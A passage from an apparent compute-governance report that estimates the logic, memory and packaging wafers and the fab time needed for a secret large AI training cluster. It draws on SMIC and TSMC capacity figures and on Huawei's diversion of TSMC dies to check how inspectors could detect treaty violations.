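The same is true of Huawei's longer-term plan to stack logic dies, which should reach the Ascend line in 2030. A stacked chip takes up less room, but every layer still has to come from a wafer. Until SMIC has a much denser process, only better yields or more efficient designs can greatly increase the computing it gets from each wafer. A verifier updating the SMIC estimate should therefore pay more attention to news about yields than to Huawei's announcements of faster chips.

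### An older process

A violator without access to even a 7 nm process could use an older one, such as the TSMC 12 nm process used to make Nvidia's V100, introduced in 2017. That process is a refinement of TSMC's 16 nm process and roughly equivalent to other companies' 14 nm processes. The V100's die is about as large as the H100's, but its peak 16-bit performance is only 125 trillion FLOP/s, about an eighth of the H100's.

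At the reference yields, a wafer of V100 dies supplies 5.3 H100-equivalents, so the reference run would take about 30,500 wafers, only 28% more than with the 910C at a 30% yield. A mature 14 nm line might well have better yields than the reference case assumes. At an 85% yield, the run would take about 25,000 wafers, and SMIC's 7 nm process would lose almost all of its advantage. A modern design could need even fewer wafers, because the V100 uses part of its area for scientific calculations that AI training doesn't need.

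Using the chips would be the harder part. The run would take about 1.3 million V100s, eight times the number of H100s. Nvidia's server with eight V100s draws up to 3.5 kilowatts, so the cluster would draw about 560 megawatts before cooling, compared with 210 megawatts for the H100s. Connecting that many chips would also make 40% utilisation very hard to achieve, and at 20% the run would need twice as many wafers and chips and twice the power.

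Under a ban at 1e24 FLOP, these difficulties mostly disappear. A 90-day run would need about 2,600 V100s, which would take 61 wafers to make and would draw a little over a megawatt. Inspectors enforcing such a low limit would have to watch 14 nm fabs as well as the most advanced ones.

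## Add the memory and packaging wafers

The 3,900 wafers in the reference case supply only the H100s' logic dies. The high-bandwidth memory and the base that connects it to the logic take about seven times as many.

### Memory wafers

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer stacks several thin DRAM dies on a base die that controls them, and connects the layers with vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). This lets the stack exchange 1,024 bits with the processor at a time, 16 times as many as a standard memory module.

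The number of memory wafers follows from the contents of one H100:

memory wafers = accelerators × stacks per accelerator × dies per stack ÷ (packaging yield × dies per wafer × memory yield)

The main version of the H100 has five working 16 GB stacks of HBM and a dummy piece of silicon in the sixth position, according to *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023). AnandTech's *SK Hynix Announces Its First HBM3 Memory* reports that SK hynix, the Korean company that then made almost all HBM of this generation, uses eight DRAM dies in a 16 GB stack. The teardown in TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* supports this count, since it found 16-gigabit dies in a chip of the H100's generation, and eight of those hold 16 GB. Each H100 therefore contains 40 DRAM dies.

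*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) puts the density of SK hynix's HBM3 at 0.16 gigabits per mm². At that density, a 16-gigabit die measures 100 mm², and about 640 fit on a wafer. The research firm TrendForce estimated yield at 50% to 60% in 2024, according to I-Connect007's *HBM3e Production Surge Expected to Make Up 35% of Advanced Process Wafer*.

At the reference packaging yield of 97%, the cluster needs 6.7 million good DRAM dies. With a 55% memory yield, that takes about 19,000 memory wafers, or about five for every logic wafer.

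The yield is the least certain input. SK hynix's head of yield management said in May 2024 that the yield of HBM3E, the next generation, had almost reached 80%, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets... "HBM3E Yield Approaching 80%"*. At 80%, the cluster would need 13,100 memory wafers. Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026) reports a yield above 70% for a much newer product, but that figure comes from reliability tests during development and may not carry over to mass production. A verifier who wants the smallest sufficient number of wafers should use SK hynix's 80%.

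HBM yields are low partly because one badly bonded layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding properly, only 92% of eight-layer stacks work. TrendForce (2024) put the yield of HBM, including stacking losses, 20% to 30% below that of DDR5, the standard memory in new computers. The 55% yield probably includes stacking losses too. If it covers only the dies, the wafer count rises to about 20,700.

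The base dies need wafers as well. Epoch AI uses a standard footprint of 11 × 11 mm for an HBM stack. If the base die fills that footprint, about 520 fit on a wafer, and the cluster needs at least 1,600 more wafers.

An inspector who knows only the number of logic wafers can't tell whether a fab is supplying a cluster of H100s or H200s. Both use the same logic die, but the H200 carries 141 GB of memory instead of 80. A cluster of 162,500 H200s would need the same 3,900 logic wafers as one of H100s, but about 33,500 memory wafers, or somewhat fewer if the H200's newer memory dies are denser.

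### Packaging wafers

An HBM stack needs more than a thousand separate wires to the logic die, too many for a circuit board or an ordinary package base. In the H100's version of CoWoS, TSMC therefore places the logic die and the memory on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon that contains wiring but no transistors. It makes the interposers on 300 mm wafers, so packaging uses wafers too:

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

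To estimate packages per wafer, Epoch AI adds up the areas of the dies and memory stacks, works out the size of the interposer, and calculates how many interposers fit on a wafer. The H100's logic die takes up 814 mm² and its six memory positions 726 mm², for a total of 1,540 mm². The interposer must be larger than that because the pieces can't touch each other or the edge. Casas, writing for Wccftech, describes an interposer that TSMC developed with the chip designer Broadcom. It measures about 1,700 mm² and holds several logic dies and up to six memory stacks.

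The formula for dies per wafer gives 25 interposers at 1,700 mm², or 29 if there were no gaps. At a packaging yield of 97%, the reference cluster takes about 6,700 packaging wafers with 25 interposers per wafer, or 5,800 with 29. Epoch AI's range for the yield, 95% to 99%, changes the count by only about 2% in either direction.

The next table adds these wafers to the logic count and scales them to the proposed bans, again for 90-day runs on H100s at 40% utilisation. The base dies have no yield estimate, so their row is a minimum.

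| Part | Good parts per wafer | Wafers for 1e24 FLOP | Wafers for 1e25 FLOP | Wafers for 5e26 FLOP (reference) | Wafers for 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 43 | 8 | 77 | 3,900 | 7,700 |
| DRAM dies | 352 | 38 | 381 | 19,000 | 38,100 |
| HBM base dies | 524 | 3 | 32 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Interposers | 25 | 13 | 134 | 6,700 | 13,400 |
| All wafers | – | 62 | 624 | 31,200 | 62,400 |

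A wafer of interposers is much easier to make than a wafer of H100 dies, so the total number of wafers doesn't measure how hard they are to make. Comparing each count with the world's capacity is more useful. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* gives TrendForce forecasts for 2024 that add up to about 270,000 HBM wafers a month for Samsung, SK hynix and Micron. The reference cluster's 19,000 HBM wafers are 7% of that monthly total. Its packaging wafers are 6% to 7% of the monthly CoWoS capacity that analysts expected TSMC to have by the end of 2026. Its logic wafers are about 1% of monthly output at 3 to 5 nm in late 2025. A secret cluster would therefore take a larger share of the memory and packaging industries' capacity than of the logic industry's.

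### What four American companies used in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS supply in 2025, but only about 12% of the logic wafers made at 3 to 5 nm. Most of the other logic wafers became chips for phones, computers and networking. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four companies' AI chips combined.

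Epoch AI starts its estimate from the four companies' chip sales, which it infers largely from revenue. It moves the sales back in time, because factories use the parts weeks or months before the chips sell, and adds chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold. It then converts chips into parts with formulas like those above. To estimate the total supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from each process by an estimated price per wafer, and assumes TSMC has about 90% of the market. The CoWoS total comes from analysts' reports of capacity, and the HBM total comes from the memory makers' revenue.

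A quarterly version of the estimate, which treats delays and inventories differently, gives about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic. The logic shares differ partly because the two versions cover different periods. The quarterly version compares demand with about 3.8 million wafers made in 2025, while the other version uses 3.2 to 3.5 million from a year that ended around August 2025. This disagreement is far smaller than the gap between logic and the other two parts.

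Other analysts' estimates are close to Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 69%, and TrendForce puts it at 68%. This agreement is reassuring, but analysts read the same earnings reports, so they could share mistakes. Epoch AI also has to estimate yields and packages per wafer, and an error in either would affect every share.

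The HBM figure measures dollars rather than wafers, so it overstates the share of supply used by companies that buy the newest and most expensive memory. It also leaves out Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Groq and other designers. AI's true share of HBM is therefore above 90%, although some of the remainder may be unused capacity or an error in the estimate.

That remainder, the 13% of CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI could not assign to the four companies, was about 80,000 wafers in 2025, enough for a dozen reference clusters. One cluster would also account for little of the HBM market. At $15 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's central price for the memory in the B200, the reference cluster's memory would cost about $200 million, or 0.6% of a $35 billion market. Public data can show that AI dominates these industries, but an inspector would need the manufacturers' own records to find a missing cluster.

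### Logic wafers have become scarce too

The low logic share for 2025 no longer holds for the newest process. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin and new chips from Google, Amazon and AMD all use TSMC's 3 nm process. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of that process's output this year and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. SemiAnalysis also expected demand to exceed the process's normal capacity in the second half of 2026, and TSMC to need at least two more years to catch up.

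These percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10% to 12%, which also includes the 5 nm family, but Epoch AI expected the same change. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a shortage of packaging in late 2024 and then of memory in 2025. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced logic to become a more serious constraint as well.

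This shift makes an inspector's job at TSMC somewhat easier. If most 3 nm wafers are officially for AI, a fab has fewer phone wafers among which to hide some AI chips, though it still has plenty. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3 nm wafers to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubins. The reference run needs 18,400 to 38,500 Rubins, so diverting about 1% of the phone wafers would be enough.

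A market shortage doesn't necessarily stop a state from breaking the treaty, either. Nvidia has to outbid Apple for wafers, but a government can order a fab on its territory to give it priority. The remaining physical limits are the machines and the skills to use them, and China's memory industry is the clearest example of both limits.

### How far memory limits Huawei

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output of Ascend chips would fall from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 because the company would run out of foreign HBM. They thought that with unlimited memory it could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, because SMIC would have the capacity to supply the logic dies.

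They also point out that in trade talks with Washington, Beijing asked the United States to relax export controls on HBM, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is good evidence that the Chinese government saw memory as the tighter constraint, although negotiators may have left out requests they expected Washington to refuse.

Even so, one secret cluster needs far less memory than a national chip industry. The reference run would take 271,000 Ascend 910Cs, each with eight HBM stacks. Allowing for packaging losses, that comes to about 2.3 million stacks. China had three possible sources for them.

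The largest was a stockpile of 13 million stacks that China obtained from abroad, by SemiAnalysis's count, enough for almost six reference clusters. Samsung sold China 7 million in December 2024 alone, between the announcement of new US controls and the date of full enforcement. The sale shows up in Epoch AI's data, where the share of HBM spending that Epoch could not assign to the four American companies rose to 36% in that quarter and fell to 15% in the next. Most of the stockpile has presumably gone into chips by now, but a government that had set aside about a sixth of it could still equip a reference cluster.

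Chinese buyers also obtained some memory by importing chips with HBM attached, then removing the HBM and reusing it. SemiAnalysis, which exposed this scheme, believes it ended afterwards but doesn't rule out others.

CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, is the second source. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, slightly fewer than the reference cluster needs. At SK hynix's density and a 55% yield, 2 million stacks take about 45,000 wafers, which CXMT's DRAM lines could process in less than a week, so wafer capacity isn't the limit. The harder parts are forming the vertical connections and stacking the dies, and CXMT had not yet installed all the equipment for these steps.

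That forecast may be too low. A month earlier, Patel and colleagues had expected CXMT's capacity for vertical connections to match Micron's by the end of 2025. TrendForce put Micron's 2024 HBM capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month. At that capacity and a 55% yield, CXMT could make more than 10 million stacks a year. To make only 2 million, it would have to leave most of the equipment idle or ruin most of the stacks. SemiAnalysis attributes its low number to both slow conversion and poor yields, and calls the estimate somewhat conservative. It also uses the forecast to argue for stricter export controls, so it had little reason to understate China's prospects.

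Huawei is also developing its own HBM supply. Its affiliate XMC makes the wafers, and another company, SJSemi, stacks and packages them. In August 2025 both worked only at research scale but planned to expand. The slow memory in the Ascend 950PR is consistent with a continuing shortage of good HBM, but Huawei designed that chip for a task that needs less bandwidth, so the slow memory doesn't prove there is a shortage.

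HBM supply therefore probably limited how many Ascends Huawei could sell in 2026. That shortage is much weaker evidence that China couldn't equip one secret cluster, because one year of CXMT's output, even on the low forecast, would supply most of the HBM the cluster needs.

### Would it be enough to monitor memory?

HBM factories seem a good place for inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and argue that this makes production feasible to monitor. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so a missing batch has few innocent explanations. The reference cluster also takes five times as many memory wafers as logic wafers. Inspectors don't need to watch every DRAM line, because turning DRAM into HBM requires equipment for making vertical connections and stacking dies.

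But an agreement that monitored only HBM would encourage a violator to design a chip without it. The obvious substitute is GDDR, the memory used on graphics cards, which needs no interposer. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of lecture slides by Lynskey, gives a bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes a second for Nvidia's RTX 5090, which uses GDDR, and 3.4 for the H100, which uses HBM.

How much this slows training depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it reads. An H100 has to do about 290 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the same chip with GDDR would have to do about 550. Multiplying two square matrices of 16-bit numbers with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes, so the chip does at most n/3 operations per byte. The H100 therefore runs at full speed on matrices with about 900 rows or more, and the GDDR version would need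 about 1,650. Large models without a mixture of experts can use multiplications well above both sizes, so they might lose little speed. Mixture-of-experts models use smaller multiplications and would slow down more.

The problem is even worse for text generation. When a model writes a single answer, the chip does only about one operation for every byte of the model it reads, so halving the bandwidth halves the speed. Developers get more operations per byte by generating many answers at once, but each answer in progress also takes up memory. Patel and colleagues therefore consider GDDR and LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, unsuitable for leading models that rely on reinforcement learning.

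If the whole training run slowed in proportion to bandwidth, the reference run would need about 307,000 chips with GDDR instead of 162,500 H100s, and 7,300 logic wafers instead of 3,900. The violator would need no HBM and no interposers, which together take 27,300 wafers in the reference case. It would still have to buy or make ordinary memory. The Decoder reports that HBM uses roughly three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM, so giving each chip 80 GB would take about 12,000 wafers. That is less than 1% of the world's monthly DRAM output, and almost every electronics company buys such memory.

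Those numbers somewhat understate the violator's difficulties. Fitting 80 GB of GDDR around one chip is difficult, and with less memory per chip, developers have to split a model across more chips and send more data between them. The cluster would also need nearly twice as many chips, and nearly twice the power and cabling. Still, doubling the number of logic wafers is a modest drawback if it lets the violator avoid the part of the supply chain that inspectors watch most closely.

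Another substitute is SRAM, the very fast memory that designers build into the logic die. Cerebras' wafer-sized chip relies on it. SRAM takes up far more area per bit than DRAM, so an H100 has only 50 megabytes of cache, less than a thousandth of its HBM. The cluster's 162,500 chips together have about 8.1 terabytes of cache, enough to hold a model with 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters by Kundu and colleagues' estimate of the memory that training requires. But the model would be spread over every chip, and the links between servers would have to carry most of the traffic that HBM normally handles. A designer could devote more of each die to memory, but that would leave less room for arithmetic, so the cluster would need more logic wafers.

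Small clusters can't use this method with ordinary dies. The 325 H100s needed for a 90-day run at 1e24 FLOP have about 16 gigabytes of cache in total, enough for a model of only one or two billion parameters. But a violator could use GDDR instead of HBM. It would then need about 15 logic wafers rather than eight, and a limit on HBM would hardly hinder it. Even with HBM, the 325 chips would need fewer than 1,700 stacks, which a state could take from an old stockpile or remove from discarded accelerators.

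Monitoring HBM is therefore most useful against large clusters, and only as an addition to counting logic wafers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would monitor the production of both HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly. It would halt AI chip production at any facility that could not be monitored.

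## Convert wafers into months of fab output

A fab needs time to start all the wafers for a cluster, and then more time to turn the last of them into working accelerators. The formula adds the two:

time to a finished cluster = cycle time + wafers ÷ monthly starts + packaging and assembly time

Of the three terms, only the middle one, production time, shrinks as the fab gets bigger. A fab that starts 1,000 wafers a month takes 3.9 months to start the reference case's 3,900 wafers, while one that starts 100,000 a month takes about a day. But the last wafer still takes about five and a half months to go through the fab and the packaging plant, however big the fab is, so even an enormous fab could not normally supply the cluster sooner than that.

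### From wafer start to finished wafer

Yinug, statistics director of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group, wrote *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* during the 2021 chip shortage to explain why the group's members could not simply make more chips. The article puts the average cycle time at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

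Counting mask layers gives a similar answer. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a fab typically takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and the best fabs take 0.8. Its forecast of 80 to 85 layers for a 7 nm process implies about 12 weeks at one day per layer and 17 or 18 weeks at 1.5 days. A 5 nm process could have 100 layers, which would take about 14 weeks at one day per layer.

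Those layer counts date from before fabs adopted EUV machines, which can replace several exposures with one. An executive at ASML, which sells the machines, said in the same article that EUV could save at least a month at 7 nm. The H100's process uses EUV, so its cycle time may be shorter than the layer count suggests, but SMIC has to work without EUV. The calculations below use 14 weeks, the low end of Yinug's range, for both processes.

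Wafers spend much of those 14 weeks waiting for machines. A rule called Little's law relates the wait to how crowded the fab is:

cycle time = wafers in progress ÷ wafer starts per month

Semiconductor Engineering gives the example of a fab that holds 12,000 lots (boxes of 25 wafers) and finishes 4,000 a month, so its cycle time is three months. When a fab has few wafers for its number of machines, the queues disappear and each wafer takes little more than its processing time. A state could therefore get each wafer out of a secret fab sooner by building the fab larger than its output requires. A reader commented below the article that good fabs often aim for a cycle time two to three times what it would be with no waiting. If that's right, a nearly empty fab might finish a wafer in five to seven weeks.

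Inspectors can use the same law to calculate how many wafers to expect on a surprise visit. At a cycle time of 14 weeks, a fab that starts 5,000 wafers a month has about 16,000 in progress. If the fab started the reference cluster's wafers consecutively, starting them all would take 24 days, and the whole batch would then be inside the plant for more than ten weeks.

The formula also assumes that the fab already has its masks. According to Semiconductor Engineering, a traditional machine takes about 30 hours to write a complex mask, and a newer multi-beam machine takes about 10. If all 85 masks for a 7 nm chip were that complex, one machine would take 5 to 15 weeks to write the set. A declared fab that secretly makes extra copies of a legal chip avoids this delay because it already has the masks.

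### From finished wafer to finished accelerator

Epoch AI assumes that the fab finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the accelerators made from it are sold, and that packaging starts about 8 weeks (range 6 to 10) before the sale. The 10 weeks include the 8, so adding them would count packaging twice. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing the wafer and cutting it into dies before packaging.

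Fourteen weeks in the fab plus 10 weeks afterwards is 24 weeks, or 5.5 months. Yinug's maximum is 26 weeks, with 20 in the fab and 6 for packaging and testing. The two totals aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI cites an SIA study as one of its sources for the 10 weeks. Combining Yinug's range for advanced processes with Epoch AI's range for the later steps gives 22 to 34 weeks, or about five to eight months.

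A state in a hurry might be faster still. If wafers spent five to seven weeks in a nearly empty fab and the remaining steps took eight, the first accelerators would be ready in 13 to 15 weeks, a little over three months. This estimate depends partly on the reader's comment, but a verifier who wants to know the shortest possible warning time should consider it.

Epoch AI's interval ends when the accelerators are sold, before they are installed. The drug company Eli Lilly assembled a cluster of just over 1,000 Blackwell chips in four months, which Nvidia calls fast. A state that had prepared the building, power supply and networking in advance could install chips as they arrived, so only installing the last delivery would add to the total time. The times below are slightly too short because they exclude installation.

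### Total time for fabs of different sizes

The next table applies the formula to the H100 case and to the 24,000 wafers the reference run would require using Huawei's 910C at a 30% yield. The total is the production time plus 5.5 months.

| Wafer starts per month | H100 case: production time | H100 case: total | 7 nm case: production time | 7 nm case: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 months | 9.4 months | 24 months | 29.5 months |
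| 5,000 | 0.8 months | 6.3 months | 4.8 months | 10.3 months |
| 20,000 | 6 days | 5.7 months | 1.2 months | 6.7 months |
| 100,000 | 1 day | 5.6 months | 0.24 months | 5.8 months |

In the H100 case, expanding a fab from 1,000 to 5,000 wafer starts a month saves a violator about three months, while expanding from 20,000 to 100,000 saves five days. With the worse process, fab size matters over a much wider range, and a fab with 1,000 starts a month would take well over two years to make enough wafers.

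If the treaty banned runs above 1e24 FLOP, fab size would hardly matter. A run of that size needs 8 wafers of H100 dies or 48 of 910C dies, and even the smallest fab in the table could start either batch within two days. The total time would be about five and a half months at every fab in the table.

The monthly starts in the table can also be a hidden share of a larger fab's production. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month and leaves 5% of them out of its records hides as many wafers as a secret fab that starts 1,000 a month.

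Packaging or memory can take longer to produce than logic. For every logic wafer, the H100 case needs about 1.7 packaging wafers and 4.9 wafers of DRAM dies. Using the full output of a fab that starts 5,000 logic wafers a month therefore requires about 8,600 packaging wafers and 24,000 DRAM wafers a month. If the packaging plant could handle only 1,000 wafers a month, packaging for the reference cluster would take 6.7 months, far longer than the 0.8 months in the table. An analyst should calculate the production time separately for logic, memory and packaging, and use the longest.

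### Training before the last chip arrives

The totals also assume that the state waits for the complete cluster before training. That's reasonable when all the chips arrive within a few weeks. With a small fab, the first chips would sit idle for months, so the state would do better to start training with the chips it has and add the rest as they arrive.

The reference run needs 162,500 H100s for 90 days, or about 480,000 H100-months of work. A 7 nm fab with 1,000 starts a month adds 6,800 H100-equivalents to the cluster every month. After t months of deliveries, the chips have done

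½ × 6,800 × t²

The chips would complete 480,000 H100-months of work after about 12 months. Counting the initial 5.5 months, the state would finish the run about 17 months after starting its first wafer. If it waited for all the chips and then trained for 90 days, it would need more than 32 months. Training as the chips arrive would also take only about 12,000 wafers instead of 24,000, because the early chips work for much longer than 90 days.

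This is somewhat optimistic, since developers would have to keep changing how they divide the model among a growing number of chips. They could add chips in monthly batches, though, and a restart slowed Reflection's training for only about half an hour. So for small fabs, the table seriously overstates how long a verifier has before the forbidden model exists. But at 1,000 wafer starts a month in the H100 case, adding chips as they are made saves only about two months.

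### A new fab starts slowly

The calculation so far assumes a working fab. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. He was answering a question about customers who plan to make their own chips, so he had a reason to emphasise the difficulty. But TSMC's own schedule is consistent with his claim. The company had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026 and expects volume production there in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later.

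Other estimates are shorter. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives an average of 18 to 24 months to build a fab, but doesn't separate advanced fabs from simpler ones. Yinug estimates that it takes about 24 weeks to raise a chip's yield and volume, apparently in a fab that already exists.

As a fab ramps up production, it starts more wafers each month and a larger share of its dies are good. Suppose a state builds a fab with a capacity of 2,000 wafer starts a month and uses it to make dies the size of the H100's. Suppose also that wafer starts and die yield rise every quarter, while dies per wafer and packaging yield stay at their reference values.

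| Quarter | Wafer starts per month | Die yield | Wafers started in the quarter | Working accelerators | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 10% | 1,500 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Second | 1,000 | 25% | 3,000 | 45,100 | 54,100 |
| Third | 1,500 | 40% | 4,500 | 108,300 | 162,400 |
| Fourth | 2,000 | 50% | 6,000 | 180,400 | 342,800 |

The fab takes nine months to start enough wafers for the reference cluster. It would take 2.7 months if it ran at 2,000 starts a month and a 50% yield from the beginning. The ramp also raises the number of wafers needed from 5,400 to 9,000.

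With the 5.5 months of delays included, the last accelerators are ready 14.5 months after the first wafer start, or roughly three to four years after construction begins. The wait may be a little longer, because Semiconductor Engineering reports that cycle times are longer when a process is new.

The first quarter supplies less than 3% of the year's accelerators, and the last supplies more than half. If inspectors found the fab after six months of production and stopped it from starting more wafers, the state would end up with only a third of a reference cluster. Multiplying the year's wafers by the average of the four yields would give about 282,000 accelerators, which is 18% too few, because the fab starts most of its wafers when the yield is highest.

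Wafer starts quadruple between the first and fourth quarters of the example, which is fast but plausible. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's 3 nm output rose from 72,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 300,000 in the fourth. But TSMC had been making 3 nm chips since late 2022 and has far more experience than a secret producer would. The example's fivefold increase in yield is more optimistic, since the reported yield of Huawei's AI chips only doubled in a year.

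A state could avoid the time it takes to build a fab by converting an existing one. TSMC is openly converting 5 nm machines in Tainan to make 3 nm chips, and it shares capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines. Inspectors who rely on seeing a new fab under construction could miss a conversion inside an older plant.

### How much TSMC and China can make

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC produced about 576,000 wafers on its 5 nm family of processes in the last quarter of 2025, or 6,300 a day. The 3,900 wafers in the H100 reference case equal about 15 hours of that output. The estimate depends on the price TSMC charges per wafer, but any price in Epoch AI's range gives 14 to 16 hours.

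The figure seems to have changed little in the first quarter of 2026. TSMC's total revenue rose by 6.4%, and the 5 nm family accounted for 36% of wafer revenue. If wafer revenue grew at the same rate as the total and prices stayed the same, TSMC made about 630,000 wafers on these processes that quarter. At that rate, the reference case would take 13 hours.

Epoch AI estimates 3 nm production at 400,000 wafers a quarter in late 2025, or about 133,000 a month. TSMC was aiming for 180,000 a month by the end of 2026, along with nearly 100,000 at 2 nm, according to supply-chain sources cited in TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). At 180,000 a month, the Rubin dies for the reference run would take less than eight hours of 3 nm production. TSMC is also adding three 3 nm fabs, which should reach volume production in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

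China's capacity is far smaller. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites a February 2026 Nikkei report that China produces fewer than 20,000 wafers of advanced chips and aims to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Reuters doesn't state the period, but the industry normally quotes capacity per month. At 20,000 a month, the 7 nm case would take all of China's advanced production for more than five weeks. If SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of 45,000 for SMIC is right, the same case would take about 16 days.

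SMIC has little spare capacity, so its customers would probably notice if that many wafers went missing. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate problem for China than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the previous quarter, and the SIA considers anything above 80% full.

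At that rate, a line with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month has at most about 1,260 wafers a month to spare. Making 24,000 wafers without displacing a customer would take 19 months. It would probably take longer, since the 93.7% covers all of SMIC's fabs, including those making older chips, and its 7 nm lines are probably busier than average. A government could order SMIC to prioritize the secret chips, but then some of the 15 chipmakers would receive fewer wafers than they expected, and inspectors could ask them about it.

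This would become much easier to hide if China met its targets. At 100,000 wafers a month, the wafers for the 7 nm case would take about a week to produce. Nikkei also reported a plan to add another 500,000 wafers a month of capacity by 2030, which would cut that time to little more than a day, close to TSMC's figure now. With that much capacity, a 1% error in the declared wafer count would add up to enough wafers for the reference cluster within four months.

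## Check the method against documented chip production

Most inputs to these calculations are outsiders' estimates, but a few cases of real production offer a partial check. The most useful is also the largest known case of hidden AI chip production, in which Huawei obtained two to three million TSMC dies that US export controls barred it from buying.

### How Huawei bought dies from TSMC

Huawei used a front company to get wafers from TSMC. According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), the Chinese chip designer Sophgo ordered the wafers in 2023 and 2024 as if for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. At that time, a customer could simply lie to a chipmaker about a chip's specifications and its final user. Industry sources cited in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) said the chips went back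 to China for cutting and packaging, which would mean TSMC never handled a finished Ascend.

The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwan, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* reports that Sophgo denied being an intermediary.

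The US put Sophgo on a blacklist in January 2025, according to Verdict. That month, it also introduced the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires chipmakers to presume, with some exceptions, that any chip made at 14 or 16 nm or below is a restricted AI chip. According to Claims Journal (2025), TSMC could be fined up to twice the value of the sales, and Reuters' sources put the possible fine at $1 billion or more. In its August 2026 letter, the House committee still called this penalty "potential".

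The new rule may no longer work. In a letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that the rule depended on a licence requirement in a different rule, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025. The House committee's chairman believes that TSMC and other chipmakers have followed the new rule anyway, but he asked the department to confirm that it is still in effect.

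### The wafers and computing power behind the dies

Officials told CSIS, a Washington research centre, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put it at 2.9 million and said Huawei had paid about $500 million for the wafers.

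These estimates may not be independent. Patel and colleagues published theirs eight days after Reuters reported Heim's number and the possible fine, and half of a $1 billion fine is $500 million. The House committee's letter cites the article by Patel and colleagues as its source.

No source specifies whether its estimate counts only good dies. Patel and colleagues wrote that 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which have one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two. Those chips would need exactly 2.9 million dies, so they assumed that every die worked and no package failed. But an analyst who multiplied wafers by dies per wafer would have counted the defective dies too.

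The table therefore shows both possibilities. It uses 80 dies per wafer, as for the 910C earlier, and a packaging yield of 95%. The die yield is 70%, the same as for TSMC's other processes. Each die counts as 0.3 H100s, half of the 910C's practical value.

| Dies reported | What the figure counts | Wafers | H100-equivalents | Reference clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | All dies | 25,000 | 400,000 | 2.5 |
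| 2 million | Good dies only | 35,700 | 570,000 | 3.5 |
| 2.9 million | All dies | 36,300 | 580,000 | 3.6 |
| 2.9 million | Good dies only | 51,800 | 830,000 | 5.1 |

Every H100-equivalent in the table would be about a third higher if it were based on the 910C's theoretical performance. Patel and colleagues credit a system of 384 910Cs with 300 petaFLOP/s, or 0.79 H100s per chip.

The price offers a rough check on the number of wafers. $500 million for 2.9 million dies is $172 per die. A wafer would then have cost about $13,800 if the 2.9 million includes all dies, or $9,700 if it includes only good ones. Both are below Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, as expected for an older process, so the price doesn't show which reading is right.

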